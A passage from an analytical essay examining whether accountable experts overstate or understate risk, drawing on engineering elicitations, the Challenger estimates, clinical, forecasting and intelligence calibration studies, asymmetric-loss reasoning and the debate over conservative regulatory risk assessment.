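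Brito and Chang also seem to have divided the experts into optimists and pessimists separately for each failure, because expert MJ is a pessimist about the thrusters and an optimist about the depth sensor. The 91% therefore combines the highest opinions on each of 113 failures, and may be higher than the total any one expert would have given.

It isn't clear whether the people who designed Nereid-UI rated its risk higher than outsiders did. Brito and Chang identify the experts only by their initials. MJ and DY match Michael Jakuba and Dana Yoerger, who co-wrote a paper describing the vehicle's design, so they were probably accountable raters. For four of the failures, Brito and Chang list which experts were in the optimist and pessimist groups. DY is an optimist in all four, and MJ is a pessimist in three.

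If DY is Yoerger, he was more pessimistic than the other experts about Autosub3 in open water, and more optimistic than some colleagues about a vehicle he had helped to design. That would fit the idea that builders trust their own machines. But MJ's ratings point the other way, and four failures out of 113 are too few to support a conclusion about either man.

### The claim about aerospace experts

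Some engineers treat overestimation by experts as an established fact. Ferregut, Campos and Kreinovich, in *Reducing Over-Conservative Expert Failure Rate Estimates in the Presence of Limited Data*, write that experts' estimates of failure rates are "usually much higher than the actual observed failure rate", especially in the aerospace industry. They support this with no data or citations. They present a mathematical method for correcting such estimates but don't apply it to any real component.

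Boeing funded part of the work, so the claim may reflect what people in the industry had noticed. But Ferregut and colleagues don't identify the experts or say whether those experts were accountable for the components. They also don't say whether the experts gave their best estimates or added a margin on purpose.

Ferregut and colleagues' own figures show how hard the claim would be to prove. They say that most of these components have failed no more than five times. With five failures, they calculate, the true failure rate could be anywhere from roughly zero to twice the observed rate, so an expert who states double the observed rate for one such component may be right. An analyst could detect a general tendency by pooling many components, and their method is designed to do this by estimating the average ratio of the true failure rate to the stated one. They expect that ratio to be below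 1, but their equations also allow a ratio above 1, which would mean that the experts had been too optimistic.

### The Challenger estimates

The best-documented case in aerospace is one of underestimation. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven, Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely they had thought it was that a flight would end in the loss of the Shuttle and its crew. Their estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

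Earlier flights already provided evidence against the managers' figure. The safety officer at the launch range had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of those failures happened while engineers were still learning to build the rockets, so Feynman gave 1 in 50 as a more reasonable figure for a mature design. He thought special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The Shuttle used two such rockets on every flight. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew. Challenger was destroyed on the Shuttle programme's 25th flight after a seal failed in one of its solid rockets.

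The Space Shuttle programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights, two of which killed everyone on board, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, one or two losses would have been the most likely result. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

The record is less clear on Feynman's four estimates for the main engines, because neither accident began in one. If we read the estimates as risks per flight, the Marshall engineers' 1 in 300 gives a 64% chance of 135 flights without an engine disaster. The independent consultant's 1 or 2 in 100 gives 26% or about 7%, so he may well have rated the engines as more dangerous than they were. The comparison is rough because NASA improved the engines over the years. The managers could even have been right about the engines, although they were badly wrong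 about the vehicle as a whole.

Challenger shows that accountability doesn't reliably push risk ratings up. NASA's managers and engineers worked for the same agency and would both have had to answer for an accident, yet their estimates differed by a factor of up to a thousand. Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success so that funding would continue, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so poorly with their own engineers. If they wanted funding, their incentive was the opposite of the one at Scottish Power, where an engineer could attract money to a plant by rating its risks high. A presidential commission investigated NASA's estimates because a Shuttle had been destroyed, so the case isn't evidence of how common underestimates are.

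## Evidence from doctors, weather forecasters and intelligence analysts

Doctors, weather forecasters and intelligence analysts routinely rate risks, and researchers can often compare their ratings with what happened. These professionals are accountable for a patient or a warning, not for a machine they built. An engineer who rates her own valve as dangerous is criticising her own work, but a doctor who suspects pneumonia is not. Pride should therefore lower ratings less in these professions, while the fear of missing something remains. If accountability raises ratings, the effect should be easier to see here than in a power station.

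### Doctors and their own patients

*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981, reprinted 2009) found that doctors at an outpatient clinic overestimated the chance that patients with possible pneumonia had the disease. When doctors put the chance at 90%, only 20% of the patients had pneumonia, according to *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments* (1995), a review by the physician Neal Dawson. *The Perceived Ability of Gastroenterologists, Hepatologists and Surgeons* (Cucchetti, Evans and colleagues, 2020), apparently describing the same result, gives the figure as about 15%. By either figure, the doctors' estimate was more than four times the actual rate.

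Dawson describes a similar result for sore throats. Experienced doctors put the chance of a streptococcal infection in their adult patients at 62% on average, but only 8% of the patients had one. The doctors were also only modestly good at distinguishing infected patients from uninfected ones. Given a random patient from each group, the infected one would have the higher rating about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

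Some doctors overestimate risks, but others give fairly well-calibrated probabilities. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, is therefore too broad in saying that clinicians generally overestimate the chance of the disease they are considering. In one study, emergency-room doctors rated the chance of a heart attack in patients with chest pain. If one patient was having a heart attack and another wasn't, the doctors would have ranked the pair correctly 87% of the time. Their probabilities were mostly well calibrated, though too high between 30% and 70%. In *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit*, four types of physician gave survival probabilities for patients admitted to intensive care, and all four were reasonably well calibrated. Other doctors overestimated deaths when they predicted whether seriously ill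 hospital patients would survive for two or six months.

Differences in feedback may explain some of this variation. An intensive care doctor soon learns whether a patient has died. If a patient with a cough recovers at home after taking antibiotics, the doctor may never learn whether it was pneumonia. Dawson notes that doctors often don't order the test that would settle a diagnosis because of cost and ethics, and gives pneumonia in outpatients as an example.

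Surgeons, by contrast, seem to underestimate risk when the outcome reflects on their own skill. In a study that Dawson cites, most surgeons estimated that their own patients died less often than patients of the surgical service as a whole. He treats this as a self-serving bias. But a few specialties, such as heart surgery and neurosurgery, have high death rates that pull up the average, so most surgeons could truthfully claim to be below it. Dawson doesn't report a comparison with each surgeon's actual death rate, which would show whether the estimates were too low.

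### Overestimates with no patient at stake

The pneumonia doctors were accountable and their ratings were too high, but this doesn't show that accountability was the cause. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) gave written scenarios to 553 primary care practitioners in the United States. Most were doctors, and about half were still in training. The practitioners estimated the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table shows their median answers, with the researchers' evidence-based ranges in brackets.

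| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

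Every median answer is above the range. The patients were imaginary, so nobody in the survey would have been held responsible for a missed diagnosis. But practitioners may have brought habits from the clinic, and a doctor who has once missed a cancer may rate every later case higher.

Much of the error was already in the estimates made before the test. The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 5/95. By Bayes' theorem, a test result multiplies the odds by a fixed number, the *likelihood ratio*, which measures the strength of the evidence. Morgan and colleagues put this ratio between 13 and 33 for a positive mammogram. Someone who started at 5% and used the correct ratio would end up between 41% and 63%. The median answer of 50% falls within that range, so it was a sensible conclusion from a starting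 estimate that was about 20 times too high.

The exercise test is different because the practitioners also gave a positive result far too much weight. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of only 2 to 2.7, so a practitioner who started at 10% should have ended up at around 20%, not 70%. They gave negative mammograms too little weight, leaving the estimate at 5% when even their own starting point should have led them to about 1% or less.

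One question was about the chance that a person who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the one who is ill and about 50 who aren't will test positive, so arithmetic alone gives a chance of about 2%. The median answer was 95%. Psychologists call this *base-rate neglect*, which means giving too little weight to how common something is.

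Some of the gaps also have less troubling explanations. Many practitioners worked in teaching hospitals, where patients are more likely to be seriously ill than the people in the scenarios. The man in the urine scenario had bacteria without the symptoms of an infection, which doctors have only gradually come to treat as a separate condition. Some practitioners may have been using an older definition, so the estimates for that scenario are weak evidence of how well they judge probability.

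#### Radiologists and lay people

If accountability or professional habit caused the excess, people without medical training should overestimate less. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, gave the same task to 28 radiologists and 25 lay people. Participants learned how common breast cancer was in a group of women, how often a computer system detected cancers and raised false alarms, and whether it had marked a particular mammogram as positive. Without seeing the mammogram, they estimated the chance of cancer on a slider.

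The radiologists overestimated the chance of cancer by an average of 30 percentage points, and the lay people by 37. Both groups gave estimates above zero even when the correct answer was zero, because the system never missed a case and had marked the mammogram as negative.

These averages exaggerate the bias, because the task left far more room to err upward than downward. Cancer affected either 0.5% or 5% of the women, and the correct answer averaged roughly 5% across all the conditions and was never above about 51%. A person who moved the slider at random would have overestimated by about 45 points on average, without any tendency to exaggerate the risk of cancer. The radiologists were still no worse than the lay people.

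Branch and Hegdé (2023), in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases*, tested whether dread of missing a cancer is one reason lay people overestimate its probability. They gave three groups the same numbers with different stories. One group judged the chance of cancer, another the chance that a motorist who had taken a breath test was drunk, and a third the chance that a drone had found an enemy sniper. All three groups overestimated by an average of 33 points.

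This is only weak evidence against the idea that people adjust their probabilities to how harmful a mistake would be. Each group had 12 or 13 people, and some people took part in more than one. Missing a sniper or a drunk driver can also lead to a death, so participants might have wanted to overestimate the probability in every story. A story in which a false alarm did more harm than a miss would have been a better test.

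Base-rate neglect can't be the full explanation either. Branch and colleagues found that it accounted for only part of the radiologists' error. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that the doctors in the pneumonia clinic seemed to use base rates correctly, yet their estimates were still too high. Dawson cites another study in which doctors diagnosing pneumonia considered abnormal findings but ignored normal ones. A doctor who counts a fever in favour of pneumonia, but doesn't count clear lungs against it, will tend to overestimate the probability of pneumonia even if she doesn't fear blame.

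Dawson also thinks that anticipated regret can raise doctors' estimates, and cites two studies in support. So accountability may well add to the error in a real clinic. But the whole gap between 90% and 20% doesn't measure its effect, because people who aren't accountable also make large errors in the same direction.

### Weather forecasts and the threshold for a warning

Weather forecasters have some of the best calibration records of any profession. A 1981 review of calibration research sponsored by the US Office of Naval Research concluded that they were "quite well calibrated" and noted that they had usually spent several years assessing probabilities (excerpted in *Calibration of Probabilities*, on the blog Daily Speculations, 2023). They also find out by the next day whether it rained, and the public complains when they are wrong. Their record shows that people can be accountable for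 a forecast without overstating the danger.

A storm warning is a decision, and a forecaster can reasonably issue one for a storm that probably won't come. Many warnings turn out to be false alarms, which can still give people the impression that forecasters exaggerate. Suppose a warning costs a town £1 million in closed shops and lost work, and saves it £10 million if the storm arrives. The warning is worth issuing whenever the chance of the storm is above 1/10. In general, if acting costs C and prevents a loss of L, the threshold is C/L.

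Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster issues 100 warnings, each on a day when she puts the chance of a storm at 20%. About 80 of them will be false alarms. If her office recorded only the warnings and not her probabilities, nobody could tell whether the false alarms came from overstated probabilities or a low threshold for issuing warnings.

Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* reports that most of the physicians he studied treated a patient as having pneumonia once their estimate of its probability passed a threshold, and that this threshold differed greatly from one physician to another. Two doctors who agree that a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia may therefore record different diagnoses. Someone inferring probabilities from those diagnoses would wrongly conclude that the more cautious doctor, whose threshold is lower, thought pneumonia was more likely.

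In the survey by Morgan and colleagues, about 73% of practitioners said they would prescribe antibiotics for suspected pneumonia even after a clear X-ray, when the real chance of pneumonia was 10% to 19%. That could be defensible if antibiotics do little harm and untreated pneumonia is dangerous. But a low threshold for treatment can't explain why the same practitioners put the chance at 50%. They might have prescribed antibiotics even with an accurate estimate, so nobody could have detected the error from the decision alone.

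The lay people in the mammogram experiment also decided whether to call patients back for further tests. They called back many patients whose chance of cancer was zero, even though any threshold above zero would have excluded them.

### Intelligence analysts and national security officials

An intelligence analyst will face an inquiry for missing an attack and lose credibility for predicting one that never comes. Fear of blame could therefore push her probabilities toward 50%, where neither outcome looks like a clear mistake. This would make her *underconfident*, meaning that she would overestimate the probability of unlikely events and underestimate that of likely ones. Whether her ratings look too high would then depend on which events she rates.

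The largest study of working analysts' forecasts fits this account. Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of a Canadian government intelligence body. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, summarizing the study in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), reports that the forecasts were systematically underconfident. When forecasts are underconfident, events rated at 20% tend to happen less than 20% of the time.

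Friedman also cites two smaller studies with different results. In one, a researcher examined 199 judgements from US intelligence estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons and found that they were quite overconfident at first but later improved. The other found that 99 forecasts by US analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. All of these analysts were answerable for their work, so accountability can't by itself determine the direction of the error.

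#### The survey of officials

Friedman's own study is much larger, but it measured something else. Between 2015 and 2023, he surveyed 1,894 national security officials taking courses at four military education institutions. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and about three-quarters were serving military personnel. Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A small share of the statements concerned future events.

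Unlike the Canadian analysts, the officials were overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that officials exaggerate threats, but the second suggests that they also dismiss things that often turn out to be true.

The officials also had a smaller bias toward believing whatever statement the survey presented. To measure it, Friedman wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions. For example, some officials rated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others rated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to at most 100%, but they added up to 110%, so officials overestimated the chance of each statement by about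 5 percentage points on average.

Friedman suggests that people find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. If so, an engineer may put the chance of failure higher when asked how likely a pump is to fail than when asked how likely it is to survive, whoever is accountable for the pump. Friedman gives the example of US intelligence analysts who concentrated on a single explanation in 2002. They concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. He thinks framing the work around the chance that Iraq was building nuclear weapons may have made this error more likely.

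The officials' professional background gave them little advantage. A group of 775 online workers took the same survey as one class at the US National War College and were about as overconfident as the officials in the study. In both groups, statements that people gave an 80% chance of being true were true 55% of the time.

Several differences could explain why the Canadian analysts and the surveyed officials erred in opposite directions. The analysts made their forecasts as part of their jobs, while the officials answered quickly during a course and would not have to defend their answers. The two groups also answered different questions, and most of the officials weren't intelligence analysts. Accountability may have made the Canadians more careful, but this comparison can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

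#### Two minutes of training

Friedman also tested whether a warning about overconfidence would help. Before starting the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read a short explanation, with a graph, of how earlier participants had been overconfident. They also read that nearly all of those participants would have scored better by being less certain. The reading took about two minutes on average. The other 643 officials started the survey without the warning.

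The officials who read the explanation had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Because chance decided who read it, we can be fairly confident that it caused the improvement. But answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than either group, and the explanation closed only about 40% of the gap between 0.291 and that score. Each official took only one survey, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts.

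Nearly all the improvement came from officials moving their answers closer to 50%. That helps people who are too certain about statements that are true about half the time, but it could do harm when the event is rare. Friedman advises officials who think an outcome is unlikely to treat its chance as closer to 40% than 10%. An engineer who followed that advice and answered 40% for a valve that sticks in 2% of years would overestimate the risk twentyfold. Before using this kind of training on people who rate rare harms, an analyst should check whether their low ratings are too low.

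### Which studies compare accountable with independent raters

None of these studies compares people who are accountable for a case with people who aren't, on the same cases. Two come close. In Branch and colleagues' study, radiologists and lay people judged the same imaginary mammograms, and in Friedman's, officials and online workers answered the same survey. But the professionals in both studies weren't accountable for the cases they judged, so the studies compare professional background, not accountability. Neither found that professionals overestimate more than other people.

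In the studies of pneumonia, sore throats and Canadian intelligence forecasts, the raters were answerable for real cases, but no independent group rated the same cases. In the intensive care study, several physicians rated the same patients, but the researchers compared the physicians by type, experience and expertise, not by who was responsible for the patient. A hospital could make this comparison cheaply by asking the treating doctor and a colleague with the same notes to separately write down a probability before the test result arrives.

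## Why accountable people may rate risk high

Few studies compare accountable and independent raters on the same real cases, so much of the argument that accountable people overestimate risk rests on reasons to expect it. The most familiar reason is fear of blame. A rating can also be high because the rater is bracing for bad news, or because several people each added a safety margin. Each cause leaves different evidence, and identifying the cause helps people decide what to do about the rating. Other pressures push accountable people toward lower ratings.

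### The cheapest figure to report

Suppose an engineer has to report the annual failure rate of a new type of valve, and tests will later reveal the true rate. If her figure is too high, the plant wastes money on spares, and she receives a penalty proportional to the error. If it is too low, a valve may injure someone, and her penalty for an error of the same size is k times as large. This is an *asymmetric loss*, meaning that the penalty is larger for errors in one direction than in the other.

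She doesn't know the true rate, but she can say how likely it is to lie below any given figure. Let r be the figure she is thinking of reporting and F the probability, in her judgement, that the true rate is below r. Now she considers raising r by a tiny amount d. If the true rate is below r, the increase makes an overstatement worse and costs her d. If the true rate is above r, the increase shrinks an understatement and saves her kd. On average the increase costs dF and saves kd(1 − F), so she should keep raising her figure until the two are equal, which happens when

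F = k/(k + 1)

If overstating and understating the risk are equally bad, k is 1 and she reports her median, the figure she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. If understating is nine times as bad, she reports her 90th percentile, which she thinks has a 90% chance of being too high.

How far this moves her depends on how unsure she is. Suppose her median is 1% and she sees a 5% chance that the true rate is above 10%. Suppose also that her belief follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of the logarithm is then ln 10/1.645, or about 1.40. With k = 9 she reports her 90th percentile, which is 1% × e^(1.28 × 1.40), or about 6%.

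The right comparison for her 6% is the mean of her belief, which is 1% × e^(σ²/2), or about 2.7%. If she held the same belief about many types of valve, and her beliefs were sound, about 2.7% of all the valves would fail each year. So 6% overstates the risk by a factor of 2.3, not the factor of six her reader may think if he compares it with the median of 1%. The mean exceeds the median because the true rate could easily be nine percentage points above 1% but can't be more than one point below it. An engineer who reports 2.7% when her colleague reports a "typical" 1% may therefore have no bias.

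A little fear of understating the risk can improve her report. With k = 3 she would report her 75th percentile, about 2.6%, which is very close to the mean. Without that fear she would report 1%, which is too low by a factor of 2.7.

This kind of overstatement should shrink as the rater learns more. If the engineer's median estimate were 1% but she saw only a 5% chance of a rate above 2%, her mean would be 1.1% and her report with k = 9 would be 1.7%, so she would overstate the risk by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.3. A rater who inflates every component's rating by the same factor, regardless of how well she knows the component, is probably following a rule or a habit.

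The derivation assumes that somebody eventually measures the true rate, whereas most employers see only whether a particular valve failed. Suppose the engineer's penalty depends on that. If the valve fails, she pays k times the gap between her figure and 100%, and if it doesn't, she pays the gap between her figure and zero. When she believes the chance of failure is p, her expected cost is

pk(1 − r) + (1 − p)r

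This is a straight line in r, so it is always lowest at one end of the scale. She minimizes it by reporting 100% if p is above 1/(k + 1) and 0% if p is below. With k = 9 the threshold is 10%, so an engineer who believes the risk is 2.7% would report 0%. Real engineers don't write 0% or 100% for a valve, but they do sort equipment into "fine" and "dangerous". A risk register with many entries at both ends of the scale and few in the middle could be a sign that managers judge people by single outcomes. If so, some of the low ratings will be too low, for the same reason that the high ones are too high.

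### Experiments on severe outcomes

People seem to shift their estimates when overestimating and underestimating have different consequences. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, reviewed the evidence and argued that they often do so without effort or awareness. In one experiment she describes, people saw several estimates of a used car's value and had to judge its "true" price. Those acting for the buyer gave more weight to the low estimates, and those acting for the seller gave more weight to the high ones.

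Weber and a colleague found a similar effect with probabilities. They asked people to put a number on a "slight chance" of skin cancer and a "slight chance" of a stomach upset. Most people gave the stomach upset the higher number, because stomach upsets are more common. But people who thought they were equally likely to get either condition gave skin cancer the higher number. Weber's explanation is that someone who underestimates the chance of cancer may skip the check-up that would have saved them, while overestimating it leads to a few unnecessary check-ups and then relief.

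In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) gave participants an unambiguous, objective representation of the probability instead of a word like "slight", which is open to interpretation. Participants still judged a controllable event more likely when its consequences were extremely bad than when they were closer to neutral. Harris and colleagues attribute this to asymmetric loss, and argue that severity doesn't bias probability estimates in itself.

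If they are right, the effect should depend on control, because an estimate affects what happens only when somebody can act on it. Someone who can neither prevent an event nor prepare for it loses nothing by underestimating its chance. Accountable raters usually have some control over their systems, so we should expect them to show the effect.

People judge a probability written as "1 in 100" to be higher than one written as "10 in 1,000", although the two are equal. In two experiments with 1,318 people, reported in *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola*, this effect was the same size for severe and mild outcomes, and it added to the tendency to judge severe outcomes as likelier. In an entry such as "1 in 100 chance of an explosion", the explosion may therefore seem likelier than it is because of both the wording and the severity.

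Other evidence shows that the shift isn't automatic. Weber cites a 1992 study by Bar-Hillel and Budescu in which people gave unbiased probabilities when asked for them directly, whether or not they wanted the event to happen. This fits her account, which predicts no shift when overestimating and underestimating have equally bad consequences, and a downward shift when overestimating has worse ones. That makes the account testable, but it means we can't predict from severity alone which way a rating will be wrong. These experiments didn't involve people accountable for a real system, so they can't show how large the effect is in a power station.

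A plant can check its own ratings for this effect by comparing two valves of the same model, one on a water line and one on a chlorine line, that run at the same pressure and get the same maintenance. Both should be about equally likely to stick. If the engineer rates the chlorine valve as much more likely to stick, she has probably let the severity of a failure raise her estimate of its probability. A form that multiplies probability by severity will then count severity twice.

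### Bracing for bad news

People may also expect the worst because it makes the result easier to bear. *Managed Expectations Theory* (Zeckhauser and Viscusi, 2025) reports four experiments with a nationally representative sample of more than 1,000 adults. People were more pleased by good outcomes that had seemed unlikely and less hurt by bad outcomes that had seemed likely. Zeckhauser and Viscusi suggest that people know this and deliberately make their estimates more pessimistic than an outsider's.

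The experiments support the claim about feelings well, but they give less direct evidence that people adjust their estimates on purpose. When participants called an outcome "likely", it happened far more often if it was good than if it was bad. Asymmetric loss could produce the same pattern, since it makes sense to warn of a bad outcome before it becomes probable. Weber also cites an experiment that doesn't fit the idea of bracing, in which people read a higher probability into the same phrase when the outcome was more attractive.

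The two explanations lead to different predictions about good outcomes. An engineer who is bracing for disappointment should be pessimistic about everything she cares about, including the chance that a project will finish early. An engineer who fears blame for a missed danger has no such reason to underrate that chance. If an engineer does underrate it, bracing is the better explanation, and promising not to blame her for mistakes is unlikely to change her ratings much.

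Whatever the motive, verbal ratings can exaggerate a risk twice. An engineer may call a serious fault "likely" at a probability too low for her to call a good outcome "likely". Her reader may then take "likely" to mean a higher probability because the fault is serious.

### Margins on top of margins

A rating can also be far too high even when each person involved has added only a modest margin. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, doubling each of five factors gave 32 times the expected risk. Analysts more often express a margin as a percentile than as a multiple, which makes the combined effect harder to see.

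Suppose a risk is the product of three independent inputs, such as how often a pipe leaks, how much gas escapes and how often there is a flame nearby. All three are lognormal with the same standard deviation, σ, on a logarithmic scale, and a different specialist supplies each one at its 95th percentile. On that scale, each figure is 1.645σ above its median, so their sum is 4.93σ above the median of the total. But the standard deviation of the total is only 1.73σ (√3σ), because independent errors partly cancel. The combined figure is therefore 2.85 standard deviations above the median, near the 99.8th percentile, and has about a 1 in 450 chance of being too low, even though each specialist accepted a 1 in 20 chance.

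The excess depends on σ. If each factor's 95th percentile is ten times its median, as in the valve example, the combined estimate is 1,000 times the median risk. The product's true 95th percentile is only 54 times that median and its mean is 19 times that median, so the combined estimate is 53 times the mean.

Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up contaminated land, seems to have had this problem. According to *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, the Environmental Protection Agency had decided that no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed at a site should face a cancer risk above its goal. The agency then instructed assessors, in its guidance, to combine so many cautious assumptions that the clean-ups would protect people far more than it had decided was necessary.

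Fear of blame may explain why each specialist added a margin, but not why the total is so large. When margins stack, ratings calculated from many uncertain inputs should exceed the record by more than ratings that people gave directly for a whole system. An analyst who has the calculation can count the inputs that contain a margin.

Some calculations overstate risk without anyone intending it. In *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, Strigini and Wright (2014) studied systems that must operate for a long time without failing. Suppose a protection system is equally likely to be flawless or to fail in 2% of uses. Treating the average, 1%, as the true failure rate gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 uses. But a flawless system has no chance of failing and a flawed one has an 87% chance of failing at least once, so the actual chance is about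 43%. Strigini and Wright prove that using the mean always errs on the pessimistic side when a single uncertain failure probability governs the whole system. An engineer who does this may be well calibrated for a single use and still overstate the lifetime risk.

### The dispute over official risk assessments

Regulators have argued for decades over whether risk estimates should include safety margins. In 1986, Nichols and Zeckhauser objected partly to the size of the margins, but they also argued that a cautious estimate can lead to a more dangerous choice. In their example, chemical A carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. An official who sees only the upper figure for B will choose A. But the overall chance of cancer from B is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, half the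 risk from A.

Uneven margins cause similar problems. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if an agency always uses results from the most sensitive animal species tested, a chemical will look more dangerous as scientists test it on more species. They also expect officials who know the figures are inflated to discount them by different amounts.

El-Shanawany (2014), in *Understanding Relative Risk*, gives an example from nuclear safety in which cautious figures hide a danger. A plant has two independent safety systems, and an accident happens only if both fail. The best estimate is that each fails on 1 in 1,000 occasions, but a cautious analyst writes 1 in 100. Switching one system off for maintenance multiplies the risk by 100 under the cautious figures, but by 1,000 under the best estimates. If the plant spends 12 hours a year in this state, those hours account for 12% of the year's risk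 under the cautious figures and 58% under the best estimates. A manager who relied on the cautious figures would therefore worry too little about maintenance.

Defenders of cautious estimates reply that underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. One member of a National Academies expert committee argued this in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to the committee's report. A traveller would rather reach the airport ten minutes early than ten minutes late, so she allows for a long queue at the desk even if there may not be one. The member argues that the public would likewise rather spend too much on safety than lose lives to an underestimated risk.

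The airport example supports putting the margin in the decision, as Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted, rather than in the estimate. The traveller can leave early without expecting a long queue.

The defenders' mathematical argument is harder to dismiss. For very uncertain risks, a figure that looks cautious may be no higher than the mean. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the mean is 14 times the median and the 90th percentile is 19 times the median. At a factor of 25, the mean almost reaches the 95th percentile. According to the National Academies appendix, cautious inputs in that case don't compound as critics claim, because each one is close to its mean.

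This is true only for extreme uncertainty. For a lognormal input, the mean reaches the 95th percentile only when the 95th percentile is about 220 times the median. In the example with three inputs, that ratio was ten, and the stacked estimate was 53 times too high. So the critics are right about inputs that are uncertain by a factor of ten, and the defenders are right when the factor is several hundred. Whether an official estimate is too high therefore depends on this ratio, which official estimates often left out.

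In *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, a 1989 law-journal article defending caution, Finkel concedes that cautious assumptions distort comparisons between risks and can discourage research. If an agency will use only the animal test that gives the highest risk, a manufacturer has no reason to pay for another test, because the result can only hurt it.

But Finkel also argues that assessors' margins may make up for risks they leave out. For example, assessors often ignored the chemicals that people breathe in from hot water while showering, and assumed that everyone is equally susceptible to cancer. In a shorter version of the article, *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, he cites a comparison in which cautious estimates from animal tests agreed fairly well, on average, with the cancer rates of people exposed to the same substances. Reliable data existed for only about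 two dozen substances, but this is one of the few checks in the dispute against what actually happened, and it doesn't support the view that such estimates are grossly inflated.

Finkel's example of the solvent methylene chloride shows how little anyone knew about the size of the margin. The Environmental Protection Agency cut its estimate of the chemical's potency by a factor of nine. Researchers at another government institute then analysed the uncertainty and found that, for a 95th-percentile estimate, the agency might well have raised the figure by a factor of 1.5 instead.

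The dispute was ongoing when the Mercatus Center (2012), a free-market research group, complained in a paper that federal risk assessments still contained hidden policy choices.

### Pressures towards low ratings

The formula for the report with the lowest expected loss can also give a rating below the median. Suppose the owner of the valve factory has the same belief as the engineer, with a median of 1% and a 5% chance of a rate above 10%. He loses a contract if the rating is too high, so an overstatement costs him nine times as much as an understatement. His k is 1/9, so he should report his 10th percentile, which is about 0.17%. The engineer's 6% is 36 times higher, although they agree about the valve.

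Commercial pressure also has more influence when accidents are rare. A delay is certain and immediate, while an accident may never happen, or may happen after the responsible manager has left. Suppose an accident would hurt a manager 20 times as much as a delay, the chance of one is 1% a year, and she will stay in the job for three years. She has about a 3% chance of being there for an accident, so the expected harm to her is 0.6 times that of a delay. If she thought only of herself, she would accept the risk rather than postpone the launch. Fear of blame weakens as accidents become rarer, even if an accident would end the manager's career. The NASA managers who put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 had a launch programme to protect.

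If commercial pressure influences risk ratings, they are likely to fall as a deadline approaches, even if nobody has learned anything new about the system. They are also likely to cluster just below the level that would require a delay or a redesign.

Pride can lower ratings even when no money is involved. A failure reflects badly on the person who designed the part, and predicting one's own failure is unpleasant. Pride may have influenced the surgeons who thought their patients died less often than their colleagues' patients, though some of them were probably right. An engineering firm could test for this by comparing the ratings designers give their own parts with those they give bought-in parts that have a similar test record.

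The *illusion of control* is the belief that one has more influence over an outcome than one does. An operator who trusts himself to catch a fault in time will omit from his rating the faults he expects to catch. In experiments published in 2011, Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore found that people overestimated their control mainly when they had little of it. The illusion should therefore affect an operator who watches a largely automatic process more than one who works the valves by hand. Asking him to rate the same system with a stranger at the controls would show how much his confidence in the system depends on his confidence in himself.

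### Accountability that makes people think harder

Accountability can also reduce errors. In *The effect of accountability on loss aversion*, Vieider (2009) found that people who expected to have to justify their decisions to someone else showed less loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. His explanation is that they thought more about the decision, which kept their emotional reactions in check. He measured choices, not probability estimates, so the result doesn't show that accountable people rate risks more accurately. But it does count against the idea that accountability simply makes people more fearful.

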